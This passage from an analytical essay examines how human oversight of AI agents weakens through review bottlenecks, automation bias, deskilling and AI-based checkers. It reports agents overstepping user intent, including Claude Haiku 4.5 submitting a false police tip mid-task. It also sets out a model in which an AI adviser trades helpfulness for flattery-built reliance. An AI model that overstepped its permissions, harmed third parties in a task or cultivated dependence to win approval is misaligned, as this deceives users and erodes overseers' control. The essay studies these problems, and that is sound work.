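Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, extend the argument from single markets to the whole economy. They consider transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people. Once it exists, they argue, cut-throat competition may force people and firms to give up discretion they would rather keep. Human decisions would be orders of magnitude slower than the AI's, and relying on them would severely limit growth. They think somebody would eventually seize the opportunity to grow faster by handing decisions to AI, and they expect the handover to be irreversible.

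Human approval can become the bottleneck when agents speed up the work. Suppose an order takes eight hours of work and then waits two hours for a manager's approval. If agents cut the work to five minutes, the order takes two hours and five minutes, and 96% of that time is spent waiting for approval. Faster agents could save at most another five minutes, so any larger saving has to come from the approval step.

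But a manager can also approve rules instead of individual orders. A supermarket's board can meet only a few times a year without holding up the checkouts, because it sets the policies that staff and machines follow between meetings. Growth therefore makes it much harder for people to keep approving individual transactions than to keep deciding what the company should do. People who set only the rules can keep effective control if they can find out what happens under those rules.

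Growiec and Prettner take the bottleneck claim from earlier work. Their own model instead addresses how much existential risk society should accept in return for faster growth. They also assume there will be enough energy and computing hardware. If there isn't, removing the manager will speed up growth less than they suggest.

Their point about temptation is harder to answer, because a country that keeps slow human decisions leaves the gains to countries that let agents decide. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) is less fatalistic and calls the outcome "a design choice" that depends on the institutions people build around agents. This is true, but countries would have to make that choice more or less together, or accept growing at different rates.

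### What adoption figures show

If competition were already pushing firms to let agents decide, AI use would be spreading and the firms that used it most would be pulling ahead. AI use is spreading. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of American businesses using AI at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. By early December 2026 it had reached 25.0%, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Adoption was 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier. The Bureau broadened its question in November 2025 to cover AI in any business function, so older figures aren't comparable.

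Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, charted the October data and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. The share of firms using AI therefore understates its reach in the economy. In the Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), 18% of firms used AI last winter, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

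Other methods give higher figures. More than half of businesses paid for an AI product by September (St. Louis Fed, *Which businesses are using AI technology?*, 2026). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. More than two thirds of the executives regularly used AI themselves, but for an average of only an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

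Workers' own accounts also suggest that AI use is widespread but light. In August 2026, Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. A year earlier, the figures were 45% and 10%, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*. Generative AI took up 6.3% of all US working hours in May, according to a national tracker described in Nordqvist's *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (2026).

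None of this measures delegation, because an employee who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email and then sends it has given up no authority. The consultancy McKinsey comes closer by asking companies about agents that plan and carry out several steps in a workflow. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at large organisations were scaling up such agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

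Many deployed agents also work under close supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems, of which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate them. A firm can therefore adopt agents widely and still let them decide rather little.

There is much less evidence that firms using AI are pulling ahead. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 37% of respondents attributed any operating profit to AI, about the same share as in 2025. Only 6% said that AI had brought significant value and at least 5% of their profit. Based on these figures, most firms don't yet seem to have the growth advantage that drives the market-share model. Delegation could still spread without that advantage if firms copy one another. 60% of respondents expected their organisations to spend more on AI over the next year.

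The 6% who gained most were also more likely than others to have decided when a person must check an AI system's output. This seems to count against the claim that oversight is a handicap. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from 92 respondents, and well-run companies may be better both at making money from AI and at writing rules for it. Such rules could also go along with a good deal of delegation, since they also establish which outputs nobody needs to check.

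### Slow averages and fast industries

These figures fit the view of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology" whose effects on society take much longer to arrive than the inventions behind them. *AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of a method from the products that companies make with it, and both from the period in which people and organisations adapt to those products. Factories, for example, took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because their owners first had to rearrange the machinery and the work. Tinkoff and colleagues similarly think that companies' ability to absorb change increasingly limits AI adoption.

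Narayanan and Kapoor also expect firms to benefit from keeping control, because a poorly controlled system makes too many expensive mistakes to be good business. In the review condition, this means they expect *p* × *L* to stay high enough to justify the cost of supervision. oliviahelens's *AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes their description of AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". Their case is strongest where mistakes are costly and the firm has to pay for them, and weaker for frequent decisions where mistakes cost little, because better agents remove the financial reason to check.

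In reply, oliviahelens argues that a change can start gradually and still end in something unlike earlier technologies. Slow adoption so far is therefore only weak evidence about how much control people will eventually keep. One industry can also adopt agents quickly while the national average rises slowly. If an industry that makes up 5% of the economy handed all its decisions to agents within five years, the national average would rise by only one percentage point a year.

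Adoption is uneven enough for this to matter. Lichtenberg reports that more than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, well over twice the average. Gallup found daily use among 44% of employees in technology and 29% in finance, but between 8% and 17% in seven of the ten industries it covered. In a few AI-heavy industries, output per worker is climbing fast while payrolls shrink, according to Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026). If competition rewards delegation, the effects should appear in these industries first, though shrinking payrolls alone don't show that agents have taken over the decisions.

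Physical industries are further behind in adopting agents. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* notes that 12% of McKinsey's respondents were scaling up agents in IT but only 3% in manufacturing. However, slower industries still buy or build software, and 32% of respondents said their organisations had chosen not to buy at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. The share was about the same or a little higher among energy and materials companies. A power company could therefore keep agents out of its control room and still come to depend on code that agents wrote, which its engineers would need to understand before changing it.

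## How human review falls behind as agents act more and faster

Those engineers may have far more code to read now. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites research in which one programmer reported that a week's new code had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 since coding agents arrived. At a hypothetical 300 lines an hour, reading 15,000 lines would take 50 hours, longer than most people's working week. Human review, the third step in the argument, can shrink in this way without anyone deciding to give it up.

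### From approving each action to setting limits

In the closest form of review, the agent stops before each action that matters and a person allows or refuses it. While the agent waits, the person has to work out exactly what the action will do, what the agent did earlier and what the owner has permitted. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent instructed to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a report, then asks for permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks ordinary, so someone who sees only this last request has no reason to refuse it.

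A person can instead let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. This takes less effort per action, but the person needs a live view of the work and must understand the plan well enough to notice when the agent goes wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them. Even a simple question, such as why an agent changed its plan, can be impossible to answer in practice. The person also has to be watching, but *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of programmers supervising coding agents, found that some supervise other agents or do something unrelated while an agent works. Nor can a person interrupt an agent that finishes before they can react, as can happen in electronic trading.

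Checking a sample of actions afterwards removes the time pressure, so a reviewer can spend an hour on one suspicious case. This depends on a trustworthy record of what the agent did, and it works best when the owner can undo mistakes, because the agent has already made them by the time anyone checks.

Limits set in advance, such as spending caps, folders that an agent can't leave and lists of things it may never do, take no human time per action. But whoever writes them has to guess what the agent might try. A company can reduce the guessing by giving the AI a narrower job. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) describes a technology company that used a language model to sort customers' questions but had a simpler program send the answers. The program gave the same reply to every question of a given type, whereas the company could not predict what the model would write.

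Most people who work with agents combine several of these methods. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. About 69% of those who answered the questions on oversight said they interrupted or redirected agents mid-task, and 52% said they checked the result after the agent finished.

### How much one reviewer can see

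Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and a careful reviewer checks 60. The reviewer sees 6% of what the agent does. If the company runs 100 such agents, the same reviewer sees 0.06% of their actions, and checking everything would take 1,667 reviewers. Even if the reviewer spent 16 seconds on each action instead of a minute, they could check only about 220 an hour, or 0.22%.

A random sample of this size is more useful than it sounds, at least for finding common faults. If a fault affects a share *f* of actions, the chance that a reviewer sees it at least once in *n* checks is

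1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

A reviewer who makes 480 checks in an eight-hour shift has a 99% chance of seeing a fault that affects one action in 100, but less than a 5% chance of seeing one that affects one in 10,000. With 100 agents at work, the rarer fault would occur about 80 times during the shift. The total number of actions doesn't affect the reviewer's chances, so adding agents doesn't make a common fault harder to find, but it does lead to more damage before someone finds it.

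Mistakes outside the sample can go unnoticed for a long time. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It was supposed to be inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic notified the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Detection therefore took up to 81 days, though Anthropic may have found the tip before it told the police. An agent taking 1,000 actions an hour around the clock would take nearly two million in that time.

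Companies can save reviewers' time by having software pick out the actions that need human review. If the software refers 1% of the 100 agents' actions, people have to check 1,000 an hour, which takes about 17 reviewers. Human control then depends on which actions the software refers.

Suppose 100 of the 100,000 actions each hour are harmful. The software refers 83 of them, and the reviewers stop three quarters of those, or about 62. Of the 38 that go ahead, the reviewers approved 21 and never saw the other 17, so better reviewers could stop only some of the 21. Whoever sets the rule for referring actions may therefore have more control in practice than all 17 reviewers, even if the company's rules give the reviewers the final say.

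### How often reviewers catch mistakes

Hossain and colleagues tested how the information reviewers see affects their decisions. They had 80 volunteers judge 960 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt describing the next action took a median of 16 seconds and approved 55% of the unsafe requests. A second group, who saw the owner's instructions and a full log of the agent's steps, took 39 seconds and approved 32.5%. A third group, who saw the same facts in a form that connected the earlier steps to the request, took 33 seconds and approved 24.2%.

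The gap between the last two groups could be due to chance, but both did much better than the people with the ordinary prompt. Both also took at least twice as long, so a company that gives its reviewers enough information has to hire more reviewers or have each one check fewer actions. Even in the best group, nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests went through.

Real reviewers seldom face a stream of requests in which half are unsafe. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test by Anthropic in which danger was much rarer. In it, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared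 after 50 or more prompts. This decline has as much to do with how people come to trust machines as with speed.

Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with its own product, and these testers were not protecting their own files. Programmers who were protecting theirs might do better, but if they caught twice as many, they would still miss almost three quarters.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions, without giving a sample size or dates, that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. People often cite this figure as proof that approval has become a formality. By August 2026, Anthropic put the rate at 97%. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless.

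The dangerous-command test is better evidence. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. Some of that difference may arise because plans leave more room for disagreement, but people can also understand a plan and change it before the work starts. Practitioners' own accounts also suggest that habit plays a part. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to approve everything defeated the purpose of being faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

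Setting rules in advance ought to reduce this burden. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people without a software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action, another relied on an AI reviewer, and a third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

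The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group that used them blocked the least overreach. People who approved every action blocked 20 percentage points more, and the AI reviewer blocked 14.5 points more. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. People had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. Most participants were unwilling to decide in advance, and a limit saves time and attention only if the person who sets it is willing to do so.

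### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how supervision changes as people get used to an agent. The company analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code, where it could follow whole sessions, and from its public API, through which other companies' software uses Claude. It could see only individual actions in the API data. Claude classified the records because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading them.

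New Claude Code users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work from start to stop), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

The longest turns also grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell somewhat. A typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The sharp growth was therefore confined to a small minority of turns, though these are probably the ones in which an agent does the most between human checks.

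One reading is that people are losing oversight, since they approve fewer actions and may not look at what happens between interruptions. In the API data, people had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. By August, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission prompts turned off, which lends this reading some support.

Anthropic prefers the other reading, that experienced users target their supervision better. They watch the work and intervene when it goes wrong instead of approving every routine command. This explains the interruptions better, because people who had stopped paying attention would be unlikely to interrupt nearly twice as often. It also fits the poor results from approving individual commands, which suggest that users who stopped approving each one gave up less protection than it might seem.

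Interruptions are still a weak measure of control. In Anthropic's sample, people made 32% of them to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Neither figure shows how many dangerous actions people stopped, and counting interruptions leaves out the mistakes they missed. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with agents from the start. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not carry over from software to fields such as medicine or law, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

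### Employees as supervisors

Armstrong and Shah, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found that employees outside software also increasingly supervised work they had once done themselves when their companies introduced generative AI. Some customer service representatives now oversee a chatbot's conversation with a customer, and doctors correct notes that software has drafted from a recording of the appointment. The study covered more than 20 companies in health care and life sciences, retail, manufacturing, and finance, insurance and real estate. The research team interviewed executives, managers and employees between 2023 and 2025, according to MIT Sloan.

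Most of these companies kept a person in charge of the result, which counts against the idea that firms drop human review as soon as they adopt AI. But the companies began discussing agents only near the end of the research. Until then, their employees mostly reviewed drafts and suggestions. A draft has no effect until someone uses it, so a busy reviewer delays the work but can still stop it. An agent that works on its own can act before the reviewer gets to it, unless its owner makes it wait.

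Armstrong and Shah found that AI tools had no consistent effect on the skills jobs required. Some tools were meant to let less experienced people do a task, while others required at least as much expertise as before. At one life sciences company, an experienced employee could check AI-written sections of a drug application, but a novice could not have told whether they were right.

These employees, like the freight broker's reviewers, need a reason to check carefully. Colleagues who trust them are unlikely to challenge impressive work that contains errors, so Armstrong and Shah suggest random extra checks, like those in airport security.

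### AI systems that check other AI systems

If people can't review agents' actions fast enough, other AI systems might be able to. In August 2026, Anthropic made a form of AI review called auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Routine operations such as reading a file go ahead without review. A second AI model checks actions that could do more damage. It receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. When it blocks an action, the agent can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

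This model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with 1,053 testers, far more than the testers did, and it did no worse in long sessions. The testers caught only six commands that the model let through. If either a tester or the model could have stopped a command, the two together would have stopped 89.6%, so the testers' inattentive review would have added almost nothing to the model's check.

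AI review therefore restores the ability to look at every risky action and to keep paying attention, both of which people lose as agents multiply. It can do the same for checks after the fact. Armstrong and Shah point out that auditors who once examined a sample of a company's records can now use AI to search all of them for anomalies.

But the checker makes mistakes too. In Anthropic's test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up" some work, for example, doesn't necessarily give permission to overwrite its history. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's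 actions themselves.

Adding more AI checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Two checkers that each miss 10% of harmful actions would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but still 10% if both missed the same ones. An agent and a checker built by the same company and trained on similar data may well share some blind spots.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* followed a project in which agents both wrote and reviewed the code, and the person in charge could not realistically read all of it. New checks came about by trial and error, as failures exposed weaknesses in the old ones. This is still a form of human control, but it depends on someone noticing the failures. People need an action log that the agents can't alter, a way to measure what the checkers miss, and the authority to change which cases the checkers refer to them.

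Random sampling is a poor way to measure how many harmful actions the software misses. In the earlier example, the software lets 17 harmful actions through each hour among the 99,000 that it doesn't refer. A person who checked 60 of those 99,000 every hour would find a harmful one about once in 97 hours. Running the software on, say, 500 known bad actions in a test copy of the system would be quicker. If it missed about 17% of them, the test would measure its miss rate on actions of that kind to within roughly three percentage points, however many agents the company had. Somebody would still need to know the work well enough to write the 500 cases and to notice when agents began making mistakes that the cases didn't cover.

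## How supervisors lose skill and come to defer

The people who could write such test cases mostly learned the work by doing it. When agents take over the work, supervision can weaken in two ways. People who no longer do a task can lose the ability to judge it or take it back, which is the fourth step in the argument. People who keep the ability can stop using it because the system is usually right. The grid operator who leaves the gas plant off may have forgotten how to plan an afternoon by hand, or may remember how but see no point in overriding the program. The two cases would look the same to an observer in the control room, but they need different remedies.

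### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper on industrial plants and aircraft, describes both problems. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the operator with the rest, such as unusual faults. These are often the hardest parts of the job, and the operator no longer gets practice from routine work. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly and in a few steps. After a long period of only monitoring, the same person may overshoot, correct and overshoot again, without knowing whether the plant is faulty or their timing is off.

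Diagnosis suffers too, because people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often. Operators also need a feel for what the plant is doing now, and in manual plants some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it. Someone who suddenly has to take over has no time for this. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have.

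Monitoring is also hard, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" to monitor a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than the operator, since the operator has no good way of knowing which decisions to reject.

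Airlines later had trouble with pilots getting too little practice at manual flying. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration, citing an increase in manual handling errors, encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, both in training and on ordinary flights. Three years later, a government inspector general found that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots kept up their manual flying, and had little ability to find out how often they flew by hand. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recount this episode and cite simulator research in which pilots retained their skill at handling the controls better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. This is discouraging for people who supervise agents, whose work is nearly all thinking.

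### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known field evidence on AI comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). The study covered four Polish centres where doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the doctor's screen, and they used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

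Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for this drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, so it cannot separate the AI's effect from other changes at the time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, bringing the second period's total to 1,382 procedures. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload might explain the result. Osmani also doubted that doctors with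 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might just have changed their habits. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient hardly changed.

With the AI on, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This was below their earlier unaided rate, though the difference could be due to chance. Heavier workloads could have lowered detection whether or not the AI was on, or the doctors could have become less observant in general, with the AI only partly making up for it.

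*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before the period and 27.2% after it. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Neither group's before-and-after difference was statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a loss of skill, since its margin of error for the experienced doctors allows for a fall to about 23%.

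Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they were measured, so the effect may wear off once the AI is gone. If so, they had probably become less watchful rather than less able. One Japanese centre ran rooms with and without AI side by side for three years, and *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found no decline in the rooms without it. Doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss. These studies give little reason to think that a few months with AI does lasting damage to an experienced doctor's skill.

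### Learning less with AI

People can lose skills they don't practice for years. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system that was not AI for more than a decade. When they no longer had the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Recent experiments with AI cover much shorter periods, so they mainly test whether people learn less while it helps them. In a randomised trial, Anthropic researchers gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. The AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, while the others averaged 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer needs most. According to *Brainrot* (2026), understanding was weakest when people used the AI passively, and the assistant didn't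 make the work significantly more efficient.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 354 people solved fraction problems, some with an AI that would give them the answer if asked. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. People who had used the AI did worse and were less persistent than those who had not.

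In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. Weaker solvers may have asked more often. But the AI users' scores with help also overstated how well they would do without it, so a company that tests its reviewers only with AI help will probably overrate them.

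These experiments are more worrying for the next generation of supervisors than for today's experts, because none of them shows experts losing a skill they have had for years. If junior programmers learn less, a company could have too few people able to check agents' code in ten years, even if its present engineers forget nothing.

### Deferring to a system that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes following wrong advice from missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes one way to measure the bias, which is to have people answer first and then count how often wrong advice makes them abandon a right answer.

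*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments on doctors. In one, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real systems, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

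In another experiment, ten British breast-screening specialists read the same 60 examinations with and without AI. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed was 71% without it and 39% with it. They had the skill to find more of these cancers but used it less when the AI was there. Similarly, the people who tested Anthropic's coding agent caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on, though they are very unlikely to have forgotten how to recognize one.

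Training may not prevent people from deferring to AI. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received AI suggestions with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who didn't. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work.

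Professionals may defer less to automation in their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Those four all tested experts on tasks like the ones they do at work, while five of the nine used paid online participants who had no stake in the answer.

Deferring can also be sensible. Suppose the dispatch program correctly decides whether to start a plant 99% of the time, the operator is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The two will disagree on 10.8% of decisions, and the program will be right in 11 out of 12 disagreements. An operator who wants to be right as often as possible should always defer. Fear of blame also encourages deferring, because an operator who overrules the program and turns out to be wrong will have to explain why.

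But an operator who always defers to the program never corrects it, even though their own judgement would have differed from it in 90% of the cases where it was wrong. The company could instead ask the operator to record an opinion before seeing the program's, and have someone else investigate the disagreements. *Trusting the Tool* cites research which found that deciding first reduces over-reliance. However, the company would have to investigate about one decision in nine, which is impractical if the program issues a new plan every few minutes.

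### How an adviser gains influence

People can also give up control to a system that has no power to act. In Oberman's *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), an AI adviser only sends messages, and the user is free to ignore them. The variable *ε* is the share of the user's behaviour that follows the advice. The rest of the time, the user does what they would have done anyway. After each message, *ε* changes to

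*ε*′ = (1 − *δ*)*ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*)

where *η* is how strongly the message builds reliance, for example through flattery, and *δ* is how fast reliance fades. As *ε* approaches 1, there is less left to gain.

The adviser's reward is the user's approval. In each round it can give the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a slightly less helpful one that does. The less helpful answer costs it an amount *c* of approval straight away. But users who rely on the adviser second-guess it less and rate it higher, so each unit of reliance adds *α* to its approval in every later round. If the adviser values each round at *γ* times the one before, building reliance pays when

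*γ* > *c* / (*αη* + *c*(1 − *δ*))

Oberman gives an example with *α* = 1, *c* = 0.1, *η* = 0.01 and no fading. The threshold for *γ* is then about 0.91, so an adviser with a *γ* of 0.95 is patient enough to build reliance. The adviser loses 0.1 by sending a message that builds reliance and gains at most 0.01 in each later round, so with discounting it needs 15 later rounds to come out ahead. If its memory is wiped every 15 rounds, its best policy is to give the most helpful answer every time. With 16 rounds, it does better by building reliance at the start. If the relationship never ended, the same figures imply that it would build reliance for 64 rounds and then stop, with the user following its advice about 47% of the time.

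A safety check at launch can't prevent this, because it measures the adviser's influence on new users, and that influence changes during the conversation. A permanent cap on *ε* limits how much of their remaining control users can lose. Frequent memory wipes remove the incentive to build reliance. Neither measure reverses the effects of advice people have already followed.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the adviser can recommend anything the user could do, and that the user either obeys or ignores the advice and never uses it to work out a better plan. Oberman defines the user's power as what they could still guarantee against the worst possible adviser, so relying on a well-meaning adviser also reduces that power, although a separate term accounts for the adviser's help. The model leaves out loss of skill, which would make the user's own plans worse over time, and neither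 safeguard would prevent that loss.

In the model, the adviser's plain helpful answers also build no reliance. This seems doubtful, because the mammogram experiment used ten correct suggestions to win the radiologists' trust. If correct suggestions are enough to build reliance, an adviser could gain influence without any incentive to seek it, and removing the incentive wouldn't prevent that.

### Deference in real conversations

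Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They count people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Because a single transcript rarely shows what someone values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One example is a user who repeatedly asks what to write to a romantic partner and appears to send Claude's text word for word.

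About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, but still occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. The researchers also found signs, such as expressions of regret, that beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048% of conversations and actions in 0.018%. They think these rates are probably underestimates, since people may not return to tell a chatbot that they regret taking its advice. Moderate or severe potential for distortion occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

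Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average, which fits Oberman's assumption that reliance brings approval. Among rated conversations, the share with such potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though a change in who gives feedback could explain the rise.

Sharma and colleagues say that whether deference disempowers someone depends on how it affects their beliefs, judgements and actions. Children defer to parents and patients to doctors without necessarily being disempowered. Losing a skill isn't necessarily disempowering either. Someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars is no less empowered, unless that skill was essential for seeing the world accurately or acting on their values.

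By this definition, the grid operator isn't disempowered as long as the program does what the operator would want. But the operator has still lost effective control, because they couldn't correct the program if it went wrong. The study's low rates are therefore weak evidence about control at work, especially in software development, where a programmer could lose the ability to check code without any of these warning signs. The measurements are also rough, because another Claude model graded the conversations. The researchers report over 95% agreement between the model and people, but they count grades as agreeing if they are within one step of each other on a four-step scale.

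### Which skills people can afford to lose

People have given up many skills without losing control of the technology that replaced them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the evidence of AI-driven skill loss contested and sets it against a large body of contrary evidence from earlier technologies. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) thinks AI is different because people would lose the skill of making decisions. In Krook's view, even an AI that acted in humanity's best interests would leave people like adults under a conservatorship, whose guardian decides for them. They could either submit or choose for themselves and do worse. This view assumes that people would let AI choose their goals as well as how to achieve them, but people can lose a technical skill and still choose their own goals.

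A lost skill does little harm to control if people can judge the result without it or if others still have it. A driver who can't read a map still knows whether they have reached the hotel. Other surgeons can judge a surgeon's technique even though most patients can't. People who supervise agents have the same role as those other surgeons, so their skills are the ones worth preserving.

Some industries already require operators to practise regularly. According to Gan and Gan, an American nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence, and must pass an operating test every year. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

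Some evidence suggests that practice builds and maintains skill. Among 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent flying predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total experience did. In medical education, simulators combined with deliberate practice have taught specific skills better than traditional training. But the pilot study was observational, and Gan and Gan found no research that isolates how a change in practice affects people's later ability to detect errors unaided. Bainbridge also pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Simulators can still teach general strategies for dealing with one.

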